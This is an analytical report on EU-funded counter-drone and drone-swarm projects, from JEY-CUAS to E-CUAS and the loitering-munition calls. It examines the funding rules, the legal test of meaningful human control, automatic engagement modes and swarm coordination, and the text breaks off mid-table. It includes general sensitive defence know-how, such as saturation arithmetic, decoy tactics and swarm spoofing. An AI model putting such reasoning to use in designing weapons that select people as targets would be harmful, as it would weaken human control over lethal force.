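# European Defence Fund counter-drone and drone-swarm projects, from JEY-CUAS to E-CUAS

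## How a counter-drone or swarm project gets EU money

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's grant programme for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. Through the EDF and a smaller predecessor, the EU has paid groups of companies and research institutes to work on stopping hostile drones and making friendly drones act as a group. JEY-CUAS, a design study for a European counter-drone system, was funded under the predecessor. E-CUAS, which should turn that design into a tested prototype, is funded under the EDF. The two programmes have different rules on autonomous weapons.

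### Drones, counter-drone systems and the human operator

In everyday speech, a drone is just the aircraft. A UAS (uncrewed aerial system) also includes the ground control and the communication link between the two. Clapp (2025) makes this distinction in *Military drone systems in the EU and global context*, written for the European Parliament's research service. NATO puts all drones under 150 kg in Class I and divides the class into micro, mini and small, with boundaries that Clapp gives as 2 kg and 20 kg. Class I therefore includes both converted hobby quadcopters and aircraft that soldiers launch from a catapult.

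A C-UAS (counter-UAS) detects, tracks, identifies and stops drones. The Centre for Future Generations' *Bolstering defence and deterrence* lists radars, radio jammers, lasers and interceptor drones among the tools. Radars only find the target, and effectors act on it. Jamming a drone's signals or navigation is called a soft kill, and damaging or capturing it is called a hard kill. Command and control (C2) software connects these parts by merging the sensor data, proposing a response and passing on the order.

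In a swarm, several drones coordinate with one another and someone directs them as one system. Clapp's stricter definition requires the drones to operate autonomously "with minimal human oversight". But a swarm can be highly autonomous in flight, keeping formation or dividing up a search area, while a person still makes every decision to fire.

Systems also differ in who takes that decision, and there are roughly three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system acts against a target only after a person approves that action. Under human supervision with a veto, the system goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. In the third arrangement, the system acts and nobody has a realistic chance to intervene. Automatic engagement here means the second and third arrangements, since in neither does anyone approve the particular shot. Even the first can give a person less control than it appears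 to, because an operator who depends entirely on the machine's assessment may have effectively handed over the decision, as Santopinto (2024) points out in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, written for the French institute IRIS.

### Three programmes

The EU started with the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, which had €90 million, according to Clapp, in *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) followed and moved from research into development. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) set its budget at €500 million for 2019 and 2020. According to the European Commission's *European Defence Industrial Development Programme 2020* (2021), 26 projects shared €158.3 million in the 2020 round, of which €13.5 million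 went to JEY-CUAS, the only counter-drone project among them.

The EDF is far larger, though published figures for its budget differ. The Commission originally proposed €13 billion, and the Fund began with about €8 billion. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), as now in force, sets the budget at €9.453 billion, because a 2024 amendment added €1.5 billion. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) gives €7.3 billion. The difference is money that has gone to other EU programmes, with €1.5 billion for a planned defence industry programme, €400 million for secure communications, €260 million for ammunition production and €10 million for joint procurement. That leaves €7.283 billion, of which almost €6.5 billion is already committed, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence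 Fund in detail*.

### From work programme to qualified product

The EDF's annual work programme lists the topics it will fund. The Commission prepares it with a committee of the member states and Norway, and the states vote on it. If the committee delivers no opinion, the Commission may not adopt the draft. A company with an idea for a counter-drone system therefore has to either wait for governments to put the subject on the list or apply to an open call for small firms or disruptive technologies. ALTISS, a surveillance swarm project, got its funding through EDIDP's call for small firms.

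National experts then help to write the call topics. The European Commission's *European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) 2020 calls for proposals* (2020) shows the usual form, with a specific challenge, a scope, a set of targeted activities and the main high-level requirements. The targeted activities deserve the closest reading because they determine which stages of development the money covers. A topic that asks only for studies and a design will not produce a working prototype, however ambitious its requirements. A call text shows what governments asked for, which may differ a good deal from what companies later build.

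To apply, at least three legal entities from three countries must form a consortium. The countries can be EU members or associated states such as Norway and, since an amendment of December 2025, Ukraine. The rules are looser for single studies and disruptive technologies. Companies controlled by other countries can take part only with security guarantees approved by their host government. Few projects are close to the minimum size, and Clapp gives the average as 19 entities from eight countries.

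Governments have to commit more at later stages of development. A design must be based on military requirements that at least two countries have agreed on. From the prototype onwards, the consortium also needs written statements from at least two countries that they intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way.

The Commission checks that proposals are complete and eligible, and independent experts help it score them. In the 2020 round that funded JEY-CUAS, at least three experts gave each proposal up to five points per criterion, with double weight for excellence and for the contribution to Europe's industrial autonomy and security. Proposals that scored below 3.3 were rejected. The Commission funded the highest-ranked proposal, and funded others only if the call allowed several projects and money remained. The 2025 round drew 410 proposals, according to Defence Industry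 Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects*, and about one in seven succeeded. Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026) reported that €675 million of the €1.07 billion awarded went to development projects.

Before a winning project starts, its consortium and the Commission negotiate a grant agreement, which fixes the work, the costs and the reports due. The Commission normally opens a call in one year, then selects projects and signs agreements in the next. It announced the winners of the 2025 calls in April 2026 and aimed to finish their agreements by the end of that year. The EDF's first projects began in early 2023, two years into the programme.

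Once work begins, engineers usually hold a preliminary design review to check whether the chosen architecture can meet the requirements, then a critical design review to check whether the detailed design is mature enough to build. These reviews can be badly delayed in a multinational project. Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone with EU funding, missed a preliminary review due in September 2023 because of coordination problems between Airbus and Dassault, and Clapp warned that this could delay both the critical review and the first flight.

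The stage after design is the system prototype, which the Regulation defines as a model that "can demonstrate performance in an operational environment". Testing and qualification follow. Qualification means assembling objective evidence that the design meets its specified requirements. Some products also need certification, in which a national authority confirms that the product complies with the applicable regulations. A prototype that performs well at a demonstration may still need further work before it can be qualified or certified.

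### Who pays for what

The share of eligible costs that the EU covers depends on the stage of work. These are the maximum rates before bonuses:

| Activity | EDIDP, 2020 calls | EDF |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 90% | 100% |
| Design | 65% | 100% |
| System prototype | 20% | 20% |
| Testing, qualification, certification | 65% | 80% |

The EU deliberately funds a smaller share of the costs at the prototype stage. According to the recitals to the 2021 Regulation, defence companies cannot pay for early development themselves because governments are practically their only customers. The prototype stage is when governments usually decide whether to invest, and the 20% limit is meant to test their commitment.

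Bonuses can raise this limit. A project gains ten percentage points if it belongs to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the EU framework in which groups of member states run joint military projects. Involving small and mid-sized companies can add more, up to 35 points in all. If a PESCO project has a prototype phase with €20 million in eligible costs, the basic rate yields €4 million and the PESCO bonus another €2 million, which leaves €14 million for defence ministries or the companies to find. Even with every bonus, the EU would pay no more than €11 million. By contrast, the grant for JEY-CUAS, a study and design project with a PESCO link, covered 90% of its €15 million total cost. About a third of EDF projects, 53 of 162 in Clapp's count, have a PESCO link.

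Since December 2025, member states have had one way around the limit. They can transfer into the Fund certain EU money that they manage jointly with the Commission, and that money can pay up to the full cost of a prototype.

This funding does not buy equipment for armies. The Regulation's definition of a development action excludes "the production or use of weapons", and the EU does not own the resulting product or intellectual property. Governments have to place orders separately, with their own budgets or under other EU schemes. The statement of intent that a consortium collects from two countries is useful evidence of demand, but it is far from an order. According to Clapp, the Commission's evaluation called for better continuity between development, industrialisation and procurement, among other improvements.

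### The rule on autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the 2021 Regulation bars funding for anything that international law prohibits. It also stops the Fund from paying to develop a lethal autonomous weapon if, in strikes on people, nobody would have the "possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets it selects and engages. The EU may still fund "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

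Each of these phrases narrows the ban. A counter-drone gun that fires at a quadcopter without anyone's approval is not striking a human, so on a plain reading it is eligible even without the proviso. The proviso matters more for air defences that could also hit a crewed aircraft. Armed swarms and loitering munitions (armed drones that wait over an area and then fly into a target) may well have people among their targets, so the EU may fund them only if human control is possible or the developer can present the weapon as a defensive countermeasure.

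The wording is a compromise. Turek (2024) compares the drafts in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the disarmament group Article 36. The Commission had proposed only a recital, which left the eligibility of such weapons to future developments in international law. Parliament's first amendment would have excluded any lethal autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets without "meaningful human control" over those two steps. The final text added the words "the possibility for", the restriction to strikes against humans and the proviso. All 27 governments voted for it. Turek considers it the first binding international act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly, and sees real value in governments accepting "meaningful human control" as a legal test after some had resisted it elsewhere.

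EDIDP projects did not have to pass that test. Article 6(6) of the 2018 Regulation excluded only what international law prohibits, and no treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as such. A recital merely made the eligibility of lethal strikes without any human control subject to "developments in international law". Under the 2021 Regulation, projects begun under EDIDP keep the old rules until they close, so JEY-CUAS and ALTISS fall under the weaker 2018 rule and E-CUAS under the stronger 2021 one.

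For EDF projects, much of the practical checking happens in the ethics screening. The consortium fills in a self-assessment, and the Commission screens it with independent experts before signing the grant. Serious issues lead to a fuller assessment. The Commission can write conditions into the grant agreement, and must reject a proposal it finds ethically unacceptable. According to Turek, applicants must state under the guidelines which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If AI supports human decisions, they must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important aspects. The questions are sensible, but applicants have to answer them before they have built the system.

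Santopinto mainly objects that requiring human control is weaker than requiring a human decision. If the law required a human decision before each strike, a manufacturer could not use EU money to develop a weapon able to choose and attack people on its own. A requirement of human control allows such a weapon as long as a supervisor can step in, even if the supervisor only watches. The Regulation's text supports this objection, and the word "possibility" arguably weakens the requirement further, since control can be possible without anyone exercising it. The guidelines are stricter and call for an explanation of how people will *maintain* control, but they are easier to change than the Regulation, which never defines "control".

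The proviso draws a similar complaint, because "defensive" describes a purpose and the same hardware can also be used to attack. Santopinto's example is the S-300, an air-defence missile system that Russia has reportedly used against ground targets in Ukraine. But legislators had a reason for the exception. Parliament had already excluded autonomous anti-air systems from its definition of lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and Santopinto accepts that banning them would be absurd, since they can save more lives than they take. He also found no sign, as of April 2024, that EU money had paid for autonomous lethal technology.

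Outsiders have little means of checking. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, describes the self-assessments as "basically a box-ticking exercise". In May 2024 the network asked the Commission for the ethics documents on the first 101 EDF projects, and a month later it appealed for three that the Commission had identified but not released, according to correspondence it published as *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. The Regulation obliges the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", and ENAAT says Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, had promised members of Parliament the same. Turek, who is far more favourable to the rule, wants EDF officials to explain publicly how they apply the test of meaningful human control.

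## What JEY-CUAS designed and E-CUAS has to build

JEY-CUAS (Joint European sYstem for Countering Unmanned Aerial Systems) won the entire €13.5 million that the European Commission had set aside for counter-drone work in its 2020 call. Although the call also accepted proposals for prototyping and testing, the consortium chose studies and design and left the prototype to a later project, which became E-CUAS.

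### The design study

The Italian defence company Leonardo led the €15 million JEY-CUAS project. Unmanned Airspace's *EU launches continent-wide EUR15 million C-UAS capability development programme* and DroneXL's *EU invests €15 million in Europe-wide anti-drone project* (2021) both list 38 entities from 14 countries, and the DroneXL article gives a planned duration of two years. Defence Industry Europe's *Leonardo leads successful final demonstration of JEY-CUAS project in Italy* counts 40 partners at the end. Two organisations may have joined during the project, or the later count may include affiliates. 38 is the better number for the consortium that won the grant.

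The Spanish company Indra led work on the operational concept, meaning who would use the system and how. Leonardo and the French company Thales led work on requirements and architecture. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Indra plays key role in the development of European counter-drone systems*, Indra also led development of a jammer and a passive radar, which picks up reflections of existing radio signals without emitting its own. Indra assessed lasers, electromagnetic pulses and several kinds of physical interceptor, and helped connect the sensors and effectors to the C2 software through a standard protocol.

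JEY-CUAS seems to have stopped one design stage short of its original aim. Indra's *JEY-CUAS (Joint European sYstem for Countering Unmanned Air Systems)*, written while the partners were still discussing the plan, lists a critical design review as the objective. By the final demonstration, Indra expected the project to close with a preliminary design review, the stage before. Royal Military Academy's *jey C-UAS*, the Belgian partner's project record, also stops at the preliminary review. The detailed design therefore fell to E-CUAS.

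The final demonstration took place in Italy on 11 April 2024, before officials from the Commission and several defence ministries. It included a simulation that combined the project's sensing, C2 and neutralisation functions. The partners also connected some of their more mature equipment into a physical demonstrator and ran it from detection to neutralisation. This is decent evidence that equipment from different companies can work together under arranged conditions.

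It is hard to judge how well the system would perform in combat because no performance figures are public, including its detection range, its false alarm rate, the number of drones it can handle at once and the time it needs to stop one. Governments do have some criteria for measuring performance. PESCO's *Counter Unmanned Aerial System (C-UAS)* reports that a related Italian-led PESCO project defined key performance parameters for C2, sensors and effectors in 2022, but the values are not public.

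### The prototype

The Commission selected E-CUAS (European Counter Unmanned Aerial System) in May 2024 to continue JEY-CUAS. European Commission's *Commission invests over €1 billion in 54 ambitious defence industrial projects* (2024) lists 24 beneficiaries from 12 member states and Norway. Leonardo, which again coordinates, lists 15 industrial partners, nine small and mid-sized companies and two research institutions, 26 in total. Beneficiaries sign the grant agreement, so 24 is the figure for the formal consortium. Leonardo may have included affiliates.

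The Royal Military Academy's *European Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems* lists E-CUAS as running from 1 September 2025 to 30 May 2028. The record also lists the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal as lead, presumably of the Belgian part of the work.

Unmanned Airspace's *European Commission announces funding for the EUR 71 million E-CUAS programme* does not specify whether €71 million is the total cost of E-CUAS or the EU grant. UAS Vision's *European Commission Announces $77M Funding for European Counter-UAS Projects* treats it as EU money, which is hard to reconcile with the call's indicative budget of €43 million for the topic.

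Two other projects from the same round suggest that €71 million is the total cost:

- SEACURE, an anti-submarine project, has a total cost of €59.6 million and an EU contribution of €44.7 million, according to the European Defence Fund's *SEabed and Anti-submarine warfare Capability through Unmanned featuRe for Europe* (2024). Its topic budget was €45 million.
- ECYSAP EYE, a cyber project, costs €37.5 million in total and receives €20 million, according to the European Defence Fund's *European Cyber Situational Awareness Platform* (2024). Its topic budget was also €20 million.

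Unmanned Airspace's *European Defence Fund EUR43 million counter UAS tender* gives the topic budgets. If E-CUAS follows the same pattern, the EU pays about €43 million, or 60%, and ministries and companies have to provide the other €28 million. This is a fairly safe inference, since the EU covers only part of the cost of a prototype.

The European Commission's *2023 call topic descriptions* (2023) require the consortium to produce a detailed design and a system prototype, then test and qualify the prototype in realistic defence scenarios. The supporting countries must agree on the use cases for qualification. The consortium also has to supply drawings, analyses and a plan for later certification, though certification itself is optional. The system should protect fixed sites, temporary deployments and moving units such as convoys.

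Leonardo's own description sounds more modest. The company refers to a "technological demonstrator" and says its team will validate the solution through simulation and a physical demonstration of the mobile prototype. Other partners may build versions for fixed and deployable use. If they don't, the evidence for those uses will come mainly from simulation, a weaker basis for a purchase.

The Commission also sets a harder problem in the 2023 call. It describes current counter-drone technology as "largely ineffective" against swarms and military-grade drones such as loitering munitions, and warns that the cost per engagement may be prohibitive in a large attack. E-CUAS should therefore cope with many drones at once without becoming saturated, but only tests of the prototype will show whether it can.

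### One engagement, step by step

Neither call sets out a numbered procedure, but their requirements fit together into a sequence. Suppose a small quadcopter is approaching a military base.

The system first has to detect the drone. A radar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, whose strength depends on the target's radar cross-section. Engineers express the cross-section in decibels relative to one square metre (dBm²), so −10 means a tenth of a square metre and −20 a hundredth. The table gives the European Commission's reference values from 2020, with the more demanding "objective" values in brackets. The last column is an illustrative calculation for a radar that can just detect the Class II drone at 10 km.

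| Drone | Weight | Top speed | Typical altitude | Radar cross-section | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | under 2 kg | 80 km/h | 100 m | −20 (−30) dBm² | 3.8 km (2.1 km) |
| Mini | 2–20 kg | 100 km/h | 1,000 m | −13 (−20) dBm² | 5.6 km (3.8 km) |
| Small | 20–150 kg | 150 km/h | 1,500 m | −10 dBm² | 6.7 km |
| Class II (optional in 2020) | 150–600 kg | 300 km/h | 3,000 m | −3 dBm² | 10 km |

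A radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way out, and its echo does the same on the way back, so received power is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the radar cross-section and R the distance. For a given weakest detectable echo, the maximum range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ. A 10 dB drop divides σ by ten, which reduces the range to about 56% (the fourth root of one tenth is 0.56). Recovering the lost range through power alone would require transmitting ten times the power.

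Small drones are also slower, which makes up for some of the lost time. In the example, the Class II drone covers its 10 km in 120 seconds, while the micro drone needs about 170 seconds for 3.8 km. These times assume a clear line of sight, but a drone flying at 100 metres can stay hidden behind trees or buildings until it is much closer. Low speed can also make drones harder to detect, because conventional radars often filter out slow objects to keep birds and ground echoes off the screen.

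Radio sensors can detect the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone flying a programmed route may transmit nothing. The 2023 call therefore specifies a mix of sensors that can also find autonomous drones, with cameras, infrared, radio and acoustic sensors as examples. At this stage, the operator does little more than choose between all-round surveillance and a particular sector. The system can miss the drone, or produce so many false alarms that the operator stops taking them seriously.

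Tracking software then joins successive detections into a path and merges data from different sensors. The operator follows the resulting picture, which should update in real time. Sharp turns can break a track. When drones fly close together, the software may merge two drones into one track or split one drone into two tracks, and the operator then plans for the wrong number of drones.

Classification establishes what kind of object has been detected, and identification establishes whose it is. Under the 2023 call, machine learning on recorded signals and signatures should improve recognition. The system should also draw on civil air traffic data and the airspace control order, the military's plan for who may fly where. An operator can add information the databases lack, such as a nearby patrol having just launched its own drone. A modified drone may match nothing on record, and a hobbyist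 may fly the same model as an attacker. Even a correct identification may not reveal the purpose of the flight. In 2020 the Commission acknowledged the "current inability to determine the intent" behind an unexpected drone.

The software then assesses the risk and compares effectors. For each possible response, it should estimate the chance of success, the time needed and the chance of unwanted effects. The operator chooses from these options. A jammer fires no bullets, but it may cut friendly radio links and do nothing to a drone that navigates by camera. A gun works against that drone too, but its bullets may hit people on the ground. The 2020 call rules out missiles and air-burst munitions in civilian settings, and suggests a soft kill for a drone carrying a suspected bomb over a crowd. For convoys, the 2023 call adds danger areas that move with the vehicles and vary with the effector.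 All these estimates depend on test data and on the earlier identification, which may have mistaken a friendly drone for a hostile one.

A human in the loop matters most at approval. Under both calls, the C2 software presents the options and then coordinates the one "selected by the operator". The software should also require "minimum operator effort for decision making". That is a good aim if it leads to a clear display, but not if the operator ends up confirming whatever option is at the top. Neither call sets a minimum time for the decision or specifies what the operator should check independently.

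During neutralisation, the software directs the effector while the operator watches. The shot may miss, a jammed drone may keep flying on its own, or a damaged one may fall with its explosive intact. Neither call mentions a way to abort an engagement in progress, although national rules of engagement may require one.

Finally, the system reports the outcome. A wrong report either leaves a live drone in the air or wastes a second shot on a drone already defeated. The 2023 call adds playback for analysis and training. It does not explicitly require a log of what the operator saw and approved, though useful playback would probably need most of that information.

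### The option to fire automatically

In 2020 the European Commission wanted neutralisation to focus on "semi-autonomous (or even manual)" solutions with a human in the loop. It repeated this in 2023 and added an option for automatic engagement in critical scenarios where the tempo or number of threats rules out "human sound judgement". The automatic mode should be temporary and use only specified effectors in defined areas. The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement still apply.

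The addition is significant but not mandatory. The call uses "must" for its scope and "should" for functional requirements such as this one, so a consortium could probably propose a system without an automatic mode. Neither Leonardo nor the Royal Military Academy mentions one in its public description of E-CUAS. The EDF's ban on certain lethal autonomous weapons would not normally prevent an automatic mode, since the ban concerns strikes against humans.

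A hypothetical example illustrates the Commission's reason. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 2 km in 72 seconds. If each approval takes 10 seconds, one operator can approve seven engagements in that time. If ten drones arrive together, three get through before the operator can decide on them.

Seven approvals is a generous estimate because it assumes that everything else happens instantly. If the system needs 15 seconds to produce the first option and the effector needs 10 seconds to work after the last approval, 47 seconds remain, enough for four approvals. At 150 km/h, the top speed for a small drone in the Commission's table, the whole flight takes 48 seconds. After the same delays, 23 seconds remain, enough for two approvals.

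There are other ways to gain time. In the simple version of the example, a second operator doubles the number of approvals to 14, and so does detection at 4 km. An operator could also approve one action against a whole group, which is especially relevant for jammers and microwave weapons because they may affect several drones at once. If the only effector is a gun that takes 10 seconds per drone, automatic approval saves very little time because the gun becomes the bottleneck. The automatic mode is most useful when many separate effectors are ready to fire and drones arrive from several directions with little warning. At the original rate, even four operators could approve only 28 engagements against fifty drones.

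The Commission has identified a real problem, and the usual moral objection to autonomous weapons is weaker here because the intended target is a machine. Waiting for approval can also get people killed if the drone is carrying explosives towards a barracks. The objections are mostly about how the mode would work in practice.

Misidentification is the most direct of them. The system may shoot down a friendly drone or fire at a low-flying paraglider, and even a jammer can disable friendly equipment. How often this happens depends heavily on what else is in the air. Suppose the software wrongly marks 1% of harmless objects as hostile. On an ordinary day with 500 harmless tracks and one attacker, that produces about five false engagements for one real one. During a raid with 50 attackers and 20 harmless tracks, it produces 0.2 false engagements on average. The same software could be acceptable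 in a short raid over closed airspace and unacceptable on a normal afternoon, so the case for automatic fire depends on the limits on time and area.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, is often used to argue for keeping people in charge, but it also weakens the case for human-in-the-loop control. An operator who approves a shot every 10 seconds, using only the system's own assessment, will probably catch few of its mistakes. It may be better to use human judgement earlier, when a commander has time to decide which areas to close, which effectors to allow and which friendly drones to ground. Even then, the commander may switch on automatic mode because the software has misclassified a flock of birds as a mass attack. An enemy could also send cheap decoys to trigger automatic mode and make the defenders use up their interceptors.

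The most serious risk seems to be that the exception becomes routine, because the call does little to prevent it. It does not define "temporary", specify who may activate the mode or require a supervisor with a veto. The Commission also wants a system that runs around the clock with little operator effort, and a tired crew that expects another raid has good reason to leave automatic fire switched on. A timer that restores human approval unless a commander renews the authorisation would help, as would a log of each activation. The 2023 call does not require such safeguards, though the consortium may well include them and national rules of engagement may demand them.

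## What the swarm projects automate

Ten separately piloted drones need ten pilots, who coordinate by talking to one another. In a swarm, the drones exchange data and divide up the work themselves, so one person can direct all ten. The EU-funded projects differ widely in how much they leave that person to decide. Some automate only flight, several automate the search for threats, and the most recent are weapons.

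### How drones coordinate

The projects have published little about their own algorithms, so the techniques described here are general ones.

Under central control, a ground station or lead drone collects every drone's position and sends out orders. This tends to give the best overall plan, but planning stops if an enemy jams or destroys that station or lead drone. Under distributed control, the drones all run the same rules and work out a plan together by radio. The swarm can then keep operating after losing any one drone, though drones with different information may produce conflicting plans.

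Auctions are a common way to share out tasks. Suppose three drones have to search three areas. Each drone bids the number of minutes it needs to reach an area, and the lowest bid wins.

| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Drone C | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Drone B wins the north with a bid of 3 minutes. The lowest remaining bid is C's 5 for the south, which leaves A with the middle at 6. A central planner comparing all six possible allocations would do slightly better by sending A north and B to the middle, so that every search starts within five minutes instead of six. But the drones can run the auction without contacting the ground and rerun it whenever something changes.

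If B crashes, for example, A and C stop receiving its regular status messages and reopen the bidding for the north. But they can't easily tell a crash from a jammed radio. If B is still flying, two drones may search the same area, which wastes a few minutes. With armed drones, the same confusion could send two munitions at one target, or leave a drone following an order the operator has since withdrawn.

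Each drone usually keeps formation by following a few local rules, such as staying a minimum distance from its neighbours and matching their speed and heading. Drones can instead hold fixed positions relative to a leader, but the swarm then needs a way to choose a new leader if the first one disappears.

Communication limits how large a swarm can get. In a full mesh, where every drone has a link to every other, n drones need n(n − 1)/2 links. Ten drones need 45 links and fifty need 1,225, so a swarm five times as large needs 27 times as many. Broadcasting helps because one transmission can reach every drone in range, but all fifty then compete for the same radio channel. Alternatively, the fifty can be split into five groups of ten, with only the group leaders communicating across groups. That takes 5 × 45 links within the groups and 10 between the leaders, 235 in total. But losing a leader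 cuts off its group until the others replace it.

Common data standards make a large network easier to build. *Shelter from the swarm* (2026), an issue of the European Defence Agency's magazine *European Defence Matters*, describes a 2025 naval exercise off Portugal in which over a hundred drones, submarines and aircraft shared information in real time through Ukraine's DELTA combat management system and an open NATO standard. However, sharing a picture of the battlefield is much easier than agreeing on who does what.

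### Flying without satellites or a radio link

Navigation is the least controversial function to automate. The European Commission's *2024 call topic descriptions* (2024) set up a research contest for drones that, after losing satellite navigation, communications or both, have to reach an area a person has chosen.

A drone without satellite signals has to estimate its position from its own movements, and small errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after time t is ½bt². With an error of 0.01 m/s², the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. It therefore needs an outside reference, such as camera images that it can match against a stored map. The contest allows any mix of sensors, including infrared, radar, lidar and acoustic ones. Ukrainian companies already work on this problem, and KSE Institute's *Harnessing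 Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) lists inertial systems, triangulation from the ground and AI-based visual navigation among the methods in use.

The contest had a budget of €20 million for the competing teams, at most €5 million each, and €7 million for an organiser. The organiser tests all the systems under the same protocols, partly on data the teams have not seen and partly in the field, where the scenarios should include jamming and false satellite signals. It repeats the test campaigns, which typically last about a year, to measure progress. This testing should give much better evidence than a consortium's own demonstration. The contest won't produce equipment ready for an army, because the call excludes system prototypes.

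Defense News reported that the 2024 round funded five smaller projects on resilient drone navigation or swarming. Belgium's Royal Military Academy, which took part in JEY-CUAS, lists another such project in *STEALTH Project*. The €4 million project runs from 2023 to 2027 and is meant to keep drone swarms flying safely when an enemy jams GPS.

A swarm also needs protection against false messages. In the auction above, an attacker who took over drone B could bid one minute for whichever area mattered most, win it and leave it unsearched. STRATUS, a €19.9 million project from the EDF's 2025 round, will spend 36 months developing a layered, AI-driven cyber defence for swarms of autonomous vehicles, according to the Estonian technology company Nortal, which leads the 13 partners.

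Cyber defence can affect the use of force, because either software or an operator has to decide when to expel a suspect drone from the swarm. Letting the software decide means a false alarm removes a healthy drone from the mission, while a compromised drone can keep misleading the others until an operator confirms its expulsion. Automatic expulsion is probably better for surveillance. The choice is harder for an armed drone, because cutting it off from the swarm might also cut it off from an order to abort.

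### Searching for threats

ALTISS automates more of the work, including the choice of where to look. The French company Magellium led the project with Sagax, Radionor and M3S Belgium, and finished it in December 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU-funded drone swarms promise faster threat detection* (2026) describes long-endurance drones with a 360-degree optical sensor and a receiver that detects radio signals and estimates where they come from. One operator oversees the group. Software helps plan the mission and assigns tasks to individual drones, and onboard processing picks out events so that nobody has to watch every video feed.

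When the receiver picks up a transmission, the system automatically turns a camera towards the source, then uses image analysis to refine the location and classify the object. The camera helps because a bearing that is off by 2° produces an error of about 350 metres at a distance of 10 km. A second drone can take a bearing from another angle, and the point where the two lines cross gives a rough position, which the camera can then narrow down. The design is weaker against people who keep their radios off, because the camera then has to find them without the receiver's help.

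The European Commission calls ALTISS a major step from individually operated drones to an autonomous, integrated system. That claim is hard to check because neither the Commission's announcement nor The Brussels Times gives the size of the swarm, the conditions of any flight trials, or how often the software missed a target or raised a false alarm. The project's completion shows that the consortium did its contracted work, which is weaker evidence than a measured result.

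Accounts also differ on whether ALTISS belongs to the older EDIDP programme or to the EDF. The Brussels Times, citing the Commission, puts it in the EDF's 2021 call, which would make it subject to the stricter 2021 rule on autonomous weapons. The classification matters little in practice, because ALTISS collects intelligence and its published design includes no weapon.

A planned contest would extend automation from finding threats to suggesting responses. Under the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025), swarms of small ground robots and drones should deploy themselves, merge their sensor data, and identify and rank potential threats to soldiers. The system may also suggest actions and plans for the operator to validate. The budget is €23 million for the teams and €7 million for the organiser. Applicants submitted 612 proposals to the 2026 calls as a whole, according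 to hartpunkt's *EDF* (2026). If the Fund follows its usual timetable, the Commission will choose the winners in 2027.

Systems in the contest must recognise classes of threat that the organiser defines in advance. Recognising unexpected threats is optional, as are jamming-resistant links within the swarm and algorithms that assign tasks by each drone's position and capacity. The European Commission does ask for computing that drones in the swarm can share, so that cheap drones can rely on a few more powerful ones. This saves money, but makes the powerful drones more valuable targets for an enemy.

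This contest does not involve weapons either, but the software's ranking of threats can shape a later decision to fire. An operator who receives a list of five threats will start at the top and may never look at what the software left out. The contest's common tests could measure how often the software makes ranking errors, and it would be just as useful to measure how often operators notice them.

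SWARM-C3 focuses on the relationship between operator and swarm. The Finnish research institute VTT leads five partners from four countries in developing a concept of operations for defensive missions on land, at sea and in the air. Such a concept is a plan for who directs a swarm and how. The project also covers decision support, communications and the operator's display, and VTT describes the work as being about the ethical use of robotic swarms. A good concept of operations would settle how many drones one person can responsibly supervise, a question the technology projects have little reason to address.

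AI-WASP, led by the Finnish company Patria, aims to enhance the "decision-making autonomy" of aerial and ground systems, according to Cybernetica, an Estonian partner. The phrase could cover anything from choosing a route to choosing a target.

### Cheap munitions in large numbers

In 2025 the Commission opened a €49 million call for cheap drone munitions that companies can mass-produce, with up to €9.8 million per project. It covers loitering munitions and small reusable drones that drop explosives, in three range classes: 5–10 km, 10–50 km and 50–200 km. Projects must build and test a prototype, and the suggested duration is 24 months.

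Defense News names four projects from the 2025 round on loitering munitions and affordable mass drone production: EURODAMM, LUMINA, SKYRAPTOR and TALON. They probably come from this call, because several of the round's munition projects will offer small firms up to €60,000 each to contribute technology, the same maximum as in the call. The four projects' designs are not public, so the call is the best available guide to how much they might automate.

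Proposals must cover autonomous flight, autonomous target acquisition and autonomous engagement, all "with meaningful human control", and must not cover fully autonomous weapon systems. The munitions should need fewer than one operator per shot. They should also be able to attack in a swarm that includes dummies, to overwhelm an enemy's air defences. The listed targets for the shortest range class include infantry.

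That last detail means that under this call the intended target may be a person, which is the case the EDF's ban addresses. The counter-drone systems' automatic modes, by contrast, are meant for incoming machines.

The call's requirements for human control are much less specific than its requirements for the munition. It does not define meaningful human control or a fully autonomous weapon. It sets no minimum accuracy for target recognition, and it does not require an operator to approve each target or be able to abort an attack. Applicants can look for synergies with the 2024 navigation contest, so technology that helps a surveillance drone navigate may also guide a munition.

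It also does not specify what the munition should do when it loses contact with its operator, which is the most important practical question. The communication link should resist detection and jamming, and the munition should navigate without satellites, but neither requirement covers what happens if the link fails.

At longer ranges the link may fail even without jamming. Over flat ground, radio reaches about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a control antenna on a 10-metre mast, a munition 50 km away drops below the radio horizon once it descends under about 80 metres. The operator would lose contact during the final dive, when an abort order might matter most. A second drone circling higher could relay the signal, which is one good reason to use a swarm.

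### Who chooses the target

The EDF's legal test asks whether meaningful human control is possible over selection and engagement when a weapon strikes people. Applied to a munition that has lost its link, it gives different answers for different designs:

| After losing the link, the munition... | Who chose the target? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
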